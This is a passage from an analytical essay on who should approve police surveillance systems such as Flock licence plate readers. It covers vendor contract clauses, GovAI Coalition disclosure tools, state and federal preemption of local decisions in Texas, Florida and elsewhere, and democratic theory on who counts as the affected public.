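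The clause on anonymised data is harder to judge. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. If Flock removed the plate number but kept each car's sightings linked together, someone could often work out whose car it was from where it spent the night. If Flock also broke the links, the risk would be much smaller. The definition the board quotes relies on "commercially available standards", which doesn't settle whether the sightings stay linked.

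The board also blames the upgrade clause for the hidden search settings in Mountain View. That is an inference, but Flock does use the clause to change products. A contract exhibit from Everett, Washington, replaces one version of a radar product for police drones with the next under the same section number. That change may be harmless, and cities generally want better equipment, but the same clause also covers changes that widen searches.

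The council heard 156 speakers on 7 May and decided not to sign the master agreement. It voted 5–4 to extend the existing plate reader contract for 12 months, at up to $200,000, and to seek competing bids, according to the Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026). It also asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation, so that one breach would cost Flock more than it earned from the extension. This did not guarantee that the contract would include the penalty, though Denver had already obtained a smaller one.

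### Leaving early

In December 2025, three of the five council members in East Palo Alto, near Mountain View, voted to renew the city's contract with Flock for three years at about $90,000 a year. They assured residents that the city could cancel at any time if anyone misused the technology, but Flock withdrew that option in the negotiations that followed. The police chief, Jeff Liu, said the company insisted that the city pay the rest of the three years at once if it left early (Mountain View Voice).

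City staff, who supported the cameras, proposed a one-year agreement that the city could leave for any reason. The council first took the item off its agenda. When it returned, two members favoured the shorter contract, two wanted to cancel, and the fifth abstained on both motions. Neither motion had a majority, so the three-year contract stood, although four of the five members had wanted something else. Mayor Webster Lincoln defended the cameras, saying they had helped solve sexual assaults while the harm from data breaches was still theoretical locally. That may be a good reason to keep them, but the majority's promise about cancelling turned out to be wrong, which badly weakens the decision under the test of revocability.

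Flock has agreed to better terms elsewhere. Hays County, Texas, could leave on 30 days' notice, according to Community Impact's *Hays County terminates automatic license plate reader contract* (2025). In Colorado, the City of Boulder negotiated the same notice period, the removal of previous financial penalties, and new data protection terms while preparing to invite bids from Flock's competitors. Boulder bargained before renewing and while considering other vendors, whereas East Palo Alto's council had already approved a three-year contract when the terms changed. Comparing two cities can't prove that this made the difference, but it fits the Berkeley board's view that a city has the most leverage before it signs.

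### Flock's answers

Flock's founder, Garrett Langley, argued in a statement from Flock Safety (2025) that its tools let each agency police according to rules set by its own elected officials, not by a private company. Lily Ho, a public affairs manager at Flock, made a similar point to Richmond's council, saying that storage and ownership of the data stay with the customer (Contra Costa News' *Split Vote Richmond Agrees to Extend Flock Contract* (2026)). The principle is sound, since few people would want a vendor to decide what the police may investigate.

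But owning the data did not help Mountain View's police find out who was searching it. Some of the company's assurances have also been wrong. Ho told East Palo Alto's council in 2025 that unauthorised agencies had never gained access indirectly, while Mountain View's statewide setting was still on. *Flock Safety credibility lost as it repeatedly lies to city councils*, by the campaign group ACLU of Maine, reports that Langley has acknowledged that the company's statements about federal pilot projects "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

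In August 2026 Flock announced changes that all its police customers must adopt by 1 January. *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that an audit tool will lock out users who search abnormally, officers will have to enter a code tying each search to a case, and the standard retention period will fall from 30 days to seven. Each customer will also be able to choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search its data. The ACLU called the shorter retention a possible step in the right direction and the rest "retreads" of inadequate measures. Security Management, a trade publication, noted that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them.

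These measures should make it harder for an officer to track a former partner. They do less to prevent what happened in Mountain View and Pflugerville, where outsiders gained access despite each city's choice. In a single day, the announcement also changed a system that thousands of communities had approved. Most residents would probably welcome shorter retention, but a detective who relied on 30 days of records had no more say in that change than Mountain View had in the nationwide search.

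### Safeguards against drift

A purpose limit lists the permitted uses of a system and rules out the others. It works best when the software enforces it. If officers can type any reason for a search, they can enter something as vague as "investigation", whereas a code from the police records system is harder to make up. A purpose limit can't stop a bug from opening the data to agencies that never agreed to the limit.

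Changes to the system itself need fresh approval. New features arrive switched off, and the vendor needs permission to turn them on. The Berkeley board asked for the city's written consent, but a police manager could sign that without telling the council. If residents would care about a change, the body that gave the first approval has to consent to it.

A sunset date ends the approval unless the council renews it, so a changed system eventually needs renewal even if nobody reported the change. Berkeley's extension for its plate readers has a sunset date, and the council must receive a review of their effectiveness and compliance at least 30 days before it. Mushkani proposes contract clauses on updates and expiry, as well as events that would trigger a new commissioning decision before the expiry date. The system also needs to be switched off at expiry, since cameras in Cleveland and Pflugerville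 kept running after their contracts ended.

Audit logs, which record who searched, when and why, help only if they are complete and someone reads the relevant parts. Mountain View's police read the wrong part of theirs, and the reports that Pflugerville's police received left out the searches that mattered. Even good audits can miss a problem in the contract. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that the police department's quarterly checks were generally accurate, but still recommended changing the Flock contract to prevent unauthorised sharing. Publishing the logs lets residents check them too, as Pflugerville residents did. North Richland Hills, near Fort Worth, put the cost of a request for its Flock records at $2.3 million, according to Hill Country News' *Texas city charges $2 million for Flock records* (2026).

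Deletion means the vendor destroys the city's records when the contract ends and certifies the destruction in writing. The Berkeley board wanted the deletion to include anonymised data. Deletion by the vendor doesn't remove copies that other agencies have already made.

### Can cities get vendors to agree?

The GovAI Coalition exists because companies were hesitant to answer when San José's privacy staff asked about their products, and staff in other governments described the same problem (City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*). About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and more than 600 public bodies now belong.

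The GovAI Coalition offers two main tools for dealing with vendors. The first, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, is a set of 23 open questions about an AI product, including how the vendor trained and tested it. For features that a customer can configure, it includes a request for "all configuration options and default settings". A full answer from Flock in 2024 would have told Mountain View about the nationwide and statewide searches. The second is a vendor agreement, an addendum that a government attaches to its contract to bind the company to the coalition's standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an article with a co-author who worked for San José, calls the fact sheet and the contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

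*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that many answers on the fact sheet lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that a buyer needs. The study drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and on 39 completed sheets. Governments wanted help assessing risk, but vendors often treated the sheet as marketing or as a low-risk chore. Vendors also had reasons to be vague, since the sheets are usually public and a candid answer can help a competitor or a lawyer. The coalition's own review mainly checks sheets for completeness rather than accuracy. The researchers did find the sheets useful for starting a conversation with a vendor.

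A sheet also describes the product only as it was on the day the vendor filled it in. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that states require vendors to submit a sheet to win a contract and again to renew it, which would at least force an update. A city could go further and make the answers part of the contract, so that a false or outdated answer is a breach. Vendors might then write even less, so the city would have to reject vague answers before signing.

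*Disclosure or Marketing?* doesn't show how often vendors accept the legal addendum. Boulder and Denver won concessions, but the company was losing customers and faced rivals with similar cameras. A small county that buys benefits software from one of a few suppliers may have much less leverage. Such a county gains most from bargaining jointly, because a vendor can refuse one buyer more easily than several hundred.

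### A re-approval clause

A clause that ties approval to the system as it stood could read as follows.

1. The council approves the system in the attached schedule, which lists its features, settings, permitted uses and storage period, the agencies that may search it, and the vendor's owner.
2. Nobody may change anything in the schedule until the council has voted for the change in public. New features arrive switched off. The vendor may install security fixes at once.
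3. Each month the vendor gives the city a full log of searches, their results and changes to settings, and the city publishes the names of the agencies that searched. The city may test the system by asking an unlisted agency to search for a city car.
4. If anything changes without a vote, for whatever reason, all access by unlisted agencies stops that day. The police tell the council within a week, and the system goes off after 30 days unless the council votes to keep it.
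5. The city may then leave without penalty, recover its payment for the unused months and require the vendor to delete its data.
6. Approval ends after 12 months, or 90 days after the vendor changes hands, unless the council renews it.

In Mountain View, the ban on unapproved changes would have added little, because the department already had a policy against such sharing. The monthly log would have mattered more. With it, staff should have had a list by mid-September 2024 of every agency that had searched the city's one camera. Comparing those names with the approved list, without reading thousands of searches, should have exposed the statewide setting within weeks of the first unapproved search instead of after 17 months.

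The council would then have had to vote in the autumn of 2024, before the city installed most of its 30 cameras. It might have accepted Flock's explanation and continued, or looked for another vendor. Canfield said that if the police had known, they would have had the conversation two or three months into the pilot. Flock had not kept records showing whether the federal searches returned any plates, which would itself have breached the third rule.

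A log from the vendor can have the same gap as Pflugerville's monthly reports, so the test search checks the settings directly. If police in another state could find a Pflugerville city car, the city would know that its settings weren't working, whatever the reports showed.

Detectives may need a system that has been suspended. The 30 days give the council time to fix the leak without shutting off the cameras, and unapproved agencies lose access in the meantime. Some vendors will still refuse the clause or charge more for it, and a council would then have to decide whether the system is worth having on the vendor's terms.

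The clause would not have applied to El Cajon, an approved partner near San Diego, because no setting had changed. El Cajon police ran about 7,000 searches through Mountain View's system in a year. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. Mountain View removed El Cajon on the day a reporter asked about it. The only protection would have been a shorter list of partners and checks on what those partners did with the data.

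## Can a state or national government overrule the local decision?

An American state can usually overrule a city by law, and the national government can do so within narrower limits. California's attorney general, for example, can sue El Cajon over its license plate data because a state law binds the police of every California city, whatever their councils prefer. A state can also get what it wants without passing a law about cameras, by banning them from its roads, cutting off grants or installing its own. States did all three in 2026.

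### Where a city gets its powers

The US Constitution doesn't mention cities or counties, which get their powers from the states. In 1906 Pennsylvania let Pittsburgh absorb the neighbouring city of Allegheny if a majority of the two cities' combined voters agreed. Allegheny's voters opposed the merger by about two to one, but Pittsburgh's outvoted them. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court upheld the merger and held that a state may change or take away a city's powers without its residents' consent.

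Two traditions determine what a city may do when no state law addresses the subject. Dillon's rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon set out in 1868, gives a city only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply and those it couldn't function without. Courts resolve doubts against the city. Under home rule, which Missouri wrote into its constitution in 1875, a city has general authority over its own affairs, often under a charter that its voters approve. Many states give home rule to only some localities. A home-rule council can usually pass a surveillance ordinance unless state law forbids it. Under Dillon's rule, the city needs a state law that authorizes the ordinance, which may be hard to find for an unusual clause such as one that lets residents sue.

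Home rule seldom protects a city from preemption. Ballotpedia's *Preemption of local laws by state governments* describes preemption as a higher government using its law to overrule a lower one. Both parties use it. Missouri's Republican legislature blocked a higher minimum wage in St. Louis, and Democratic state governments have clashed with Republican localities. The political scientist Lori Riverstone-Newell, writing in *The Local Power & Politics Review*, an advocacy publication, reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 preemption bills that advocates call "abusive" in 2022, over twice as many as in 2021. Most bills fail, but Riverstone-Newell argues that the threat alone often deters local action.

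Some states also penalize cities for ordinances that conflict with state law. Arizona's S.B. 1487, which *Hyper Preemption* (2018) classifies as a broad punitive measure, lets any state legislator ask the attorney general to investigate a local ordinance. A city that refuses to repeal an unlawful ordinance can lose its share of state revenue. In 2017, the small city of Bisbee gave up its ban on plastic bags rather than risk losing that money.

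The usual reasons for preemption are more respectable. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* mentions the need to keep policy uniform and to restrain local actions that harm people elsewhere. The second reason applies strongly to plate readers, because a city's cameras also record people from neighbouring towns.

### Limits and minimum standards

A state can limit how police use a system and leave the decision to buy it with the locality. New Hampshire's police must delete a licence plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle, while Virginia's 2025 law allows 21 days. Virginia went further with facial recognition in 2021, when it barred local police from using the software unless the legislature expressly authorised it. The next year the state allowed police to use it again under statewide conditions.

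Legislators have proposed stricter rules. The Missouri House's *HB 658* would bar local governments from buying plate readers or using plate reader data, except for readers on occupied police vehicles. The Arizona State Senate's *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2917, relating to government mass surveillance network* (2026) would list the permitted uses and require local voters to approve the cameras before a police agency deployed them. It would have given residents the vote on plate readers that Proposition 319 did not.

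Other states require localities to have an AI policy. Texas's S.B. 1964 (2025) requires a state department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for government AI, and local governments to adopt the code. Utah requires each police agency to have a policy on generative AI, and Ohio gave its school districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy on AI in schools. These laws help small governments that have nobody to write such rules. But a school board or police chief can comply by copying a model document, so residents get a published policy but not necessarily a hearing or a vote.

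### What Greg Abbott did in Texas

Texas had helped pay for many of the cameras that its governor later turned against. In 2023 the legislature added $1 to car insurance policies to fight catalytic converter theft. The law passed unanimously, and lawmakers told The Texas Tribune that nobody had discussed plate readers. A small state agency then used at least $30 million to help pay for more than 3,200 Flock cameras, equal to about a quarter of the estimated 13,000 in Texas. Almost 1,200 of them were for the state police. Governor Greg Abbott appoints six of the agency's seven board members. Under the test of authorisation, the 2023 vote is a weak basis for a camera network.

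On 27 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. *Texas freezes installation of Flock cameras along state roads* (Runnels, 2026) reported that the transport department, at Abbott's direction, also stopped issuing permits for new plate readers on state roads. Neither step required a city to remove or keep its cameras. Abbott told reporters that it was "going to be up to city officials themselves to unplug the Flock cameras", according to The Texas Tribune.

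The funding pause still affected local decisions. Dallas police cancelled 321 cameras "to ensure compliance with the Governor's directive" (Washington Examiner, *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding*, 2026), although the city could have paid for them itself. El Paso stopped using its 150. Kyle's council had voted 6–1 in April to seek up to $381,200 in state money for at least 38 existing cameras (Texas Observer, *As License Plate Readers Expand in Texas, Privacy Advocates Are Fighting Back*), but the order made that money unavailable. By 24 September, Texas agencies had unplugged at least 900 cameras, and 14 cities and counties had dropped their contracts (Runnels, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*, 2026). Dallas and El Paso account for more than half of the 900.

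The retreat from Flock began before Abbott's order, since Pflugerville's council had voted to leave two days earlier. Carrollton stayed after the order, renewing its 82 cameras on the day that Dallas's cancellations took effect. FOX 7 Austin's *Abbott pauses state funding as Texas cities ditch Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in November, said the governor had paid for thousands of cameras and would now "pretend to pump the brakes right before an election". Abbott's spokesperson said that most of the cities' money for cameras came from the federal government.

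In an earlier dispute, in April 2026, Abbott threatened to withdraw grants from cities over how their police cooperate with immigration agents. About $2.5 million was at risk in Austin, and three large cities changed their policies, according to Click2Houston's *Austin, Dallas revise police policy allowing more ICE cooperation* (2026). The threat didn't concern plate readers, so it isn't evidence that Abbott pressed cities to keep them. It does show that a governor can get cities to change a policy by threatening grants for unrelated services.

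State lawmakers may go further than the governor. In November they filed four bills to ban or restrict Flock cameras and to block state grants for them (KRGV's *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency* (2026)).

### Florida's roads and Austin's refusal

On 31 August 2026, Florida's transport department revoked every permit for local police to run license plate readers on state roads and gave agencies 30 days to remove the cameras. Governor Ron DeSantis said Florida should not become "some type of digital prison". Miami Beach's mayor, Steven Meiner, called the order a "hit to public safety", and the Miami-Dade sheriff, Rosie Cordero-Stutz, said the cameras had helped catch murderers and find missing people (Claims Journal, 2026).

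DeSantis answers to voters across Florida, and the state owns the roads. But cities that had approved cameras lost them without a hearing. David Jolly, the Democratic candidate for governor, supported restrictions but wanted the legislature to pass them, because "getting this right and in law is most important". Opponents of the cameras also have good reason to prefer a law, since a later governor can restore permits as quickly as DeSantis revoked them.

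In June 2025 Austin's city manager withdrew a proposal to continue the police department's plate readers after dozens of people came to City Hall to oppose it, according to Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025). The last of the city's 40 cameras came down late that year. The state police then installed their own readers along state roads inside Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DPS installs license plate readers in Austin* reports that they did not disclose the readers' number, locations or manufacturer. Councilmember Zo Qadri objected that the state had acted "without meaningful local input". Texas's transport department had authorised the sites, so the city could do little except limit its own officers' use of the data.

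The state police reasonably reply that a highway through Austin serves the whole state, and that a kidnapper driving to Dallas is not only Austin's concern. Their case is weaker because of who else got access to the data. They had said that only agencies with signed agreements could use it, and 206 Texas departments had signed. The Tribune found that 3,075 agencies ran roughly 615,000 searches of the network in June 2026, and that 48% of the searches came from outside Texas. Traffic infractions were the stated reason for more than 58,000 searches. After the Tribune asked about this, the state police said they would admit only agencies with agreements. They kept their existing cameras running after Abbott's order.

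A state can also forbid local rules on AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides local ordinances "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". Austin and Pflugerville have since passed rules on the surveillance technology they buy. A court could fairly read the state law as aimed at cities that regulate private companies, because a city that sets conditions on its own purchases is acting as a customer. But the wording is broad enough for a vendor or a hostile attorney general to argue that it covers city purchases too.

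| Means | Example | What a city can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | New Hampshire's three-minute deletion rule | Whether to buy plate readers |
| A ban on local use | Missouri's HB 658, a bill | Almost nothing |
| Control of roads | Florida's revoked permits | Whether to put readers on its own streets |
| Control of money | Texas's funding pause | Whether to pay for the cameras itself |
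| A state network | State police readers in Austin | Whether its own officers use the data |

### Federal attempts in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill did not clearly exempt a government's rules about its own purchases. It mentioned procurement only when exempting laws that made AI easier to adopt, so a vendor could have argued that a local surveillance ordinance was unenforceable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

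In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a law that would override them. An executive order can't preempt state law on its own. The draft was not to override state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI". This exemption doesn't mention cities, but a bill based on it would probably treat them as part of the state.

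In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The preemption covers state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A council's rules about what it buys concern the use of AI, not its development, so they should fall outside the draft. A Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would override state AI laws more generally. A city would need an explicit exemption from the Senate draft, because a rule barring the police from buying a certain product can look like an AI law.

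Congress can't order a council to keep or remove its cameras, because the Supreme Court has held that it may not command state and local officials to carry out federal policy. It can, however, attach conditions to federal money. *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* (King, 2026) describes an October bill that would withhold federal money from municipalities that use federal funds for plate readers, red-light cameras or speed cameras. Congress can also limit federal agencies. A bill by Representative Keith Self of Texas would require them to get a warrant before searching Flock data, which would address one of residents' main fears without overturning any local decision.

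### A borough and its police in England

English councils have even less protection, because Parliament can abolish them, as it did the Greater London Council in 1986. English police forces also don't answer to borough councils. In January 2023 the council of Newham, an ethnically diverse borough in east London, unanimously called for the suspension of live facial recognition there until better safeguards existed, but the Metropolitan Police continued to use it.

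Newham had no contract to cancel and no police budget to cut. The Mayor of London sets the force's budget and priorities, the Home Secretary shares responsibility for it, and the commissioner makes operational decisions. Newham's residents can vote for the Mayor of London, but they make up only about 4% of the capital's population. This arrangement makes sense because criminals cross borough boundaries and 32 separate policies would be hard to run. But it means nobody has to answer Newham's motion, even though its residents are the ones being filmed. Some American cities are in a similar position. In Kansas City and, since 2025, in St. Louis, a board made up mostly of the governor's appointees runs the police.

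### Who is the public?

The parties to all these disputes assume that some electorate is the right one. In a vote on League City's cameras, a resident who seldom drives can vote but a commuter from the next town cannot, though the cameras may record them every working day.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the underlying problem of who should take part in a democratic decision. A group can't decide its own membership by vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. History and borders have usually determined membership, but Goodin thought they were a poor basis for it. We normally let people in one territory decide together because their decisions affect one another, which suggests that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

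If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the voters are hard to identify in advance, because who is affected depends on which option wins. Goodin therefore argued for including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. He recognised that this was impractical and considered substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

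For plate readers, the principle also favours both sides. It gives a say to the commuter and the immigrant passing through, and to a family in Georgia whose stolen car might pass a Texas camera. The sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, searched the Texas state police's network 6,700 times in June. One of its corporals told the Tribune that investigators search nationwide when they can't narrow down where a vehicle has gone. Some philosophers prefer to count only the people a rule binds, which would include the drivers and leave out the family. But losing the chance to recover a car is a real loss, and ignoring it seems arbitrary.

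Equal votes are also a problem because someone who drove through League City once has less at stake than a resident whose street has three cameras. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed sharing power in proportion to people's stakes. Their idea is attractive but requires an agreed measure of stakes, which Cleveland's council members lacked when they argued over whose burden counted most.

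### Does a larger electorate have the better claim?

A state's voters include most of the commuters who cannot vote in the city. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic would protect minorities better, because a single interest would be less likely to form a majority. A state law could stop a town from putting all its cameras around one neighbourhood. It could also set the same rule for neighbouring cities, which no city can do alone. That could help a city like Richmond, whose vice mayor voted to switch its cameras back on partly because the neighbouring cities had them.

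An electorate's size can't give it the right to decide. If it did, the nation would have a better claim than Texas, and the nearly half of searches that came from other states would strengthen that claim. A larger electorate also dilutes the votes of the people who live with the result. League City has about 0.4% of Texas's population, so its residents could all oppose a system and hardly affect a statewide vote. Allegheny's voters lost their city when a larger electorate outvoted them. Statewide elections are also decided on many other issues, and the Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, while some councils reversed themselves within weeks.

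Local control also has practical advantages. Residents can question the police chief in person, and if cities choose differently, they can learn from each other's results. However, a city that shares its data nationally is no longer making a purely local decision.

Cleveland's terms came close to dividing authority by subject, and that division would also suit a city and its state. The state has its best claim over how long police keep records and which outside agencies may search them, since those rules affect drivers who can't vote in the city. The city has the better claim over whether to put cameras on its own streets. Outsiders may lose some help in solving crimes if a city refuses cameras, but if it installs them, outsiders enter its database without having had a say. The state therefore has more reason to regulate a city's cameras than to impose them.

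On this view, Florida could have let Miami Beach keep its cameras and set strict rules for the data. Texas has a stronger claim to watch its own highways than to watch Austin's streets, but people in Austin use many of those highways to get to work. The state police should at least have held a hearing in Austin before installing the cameras and told the city where they were.
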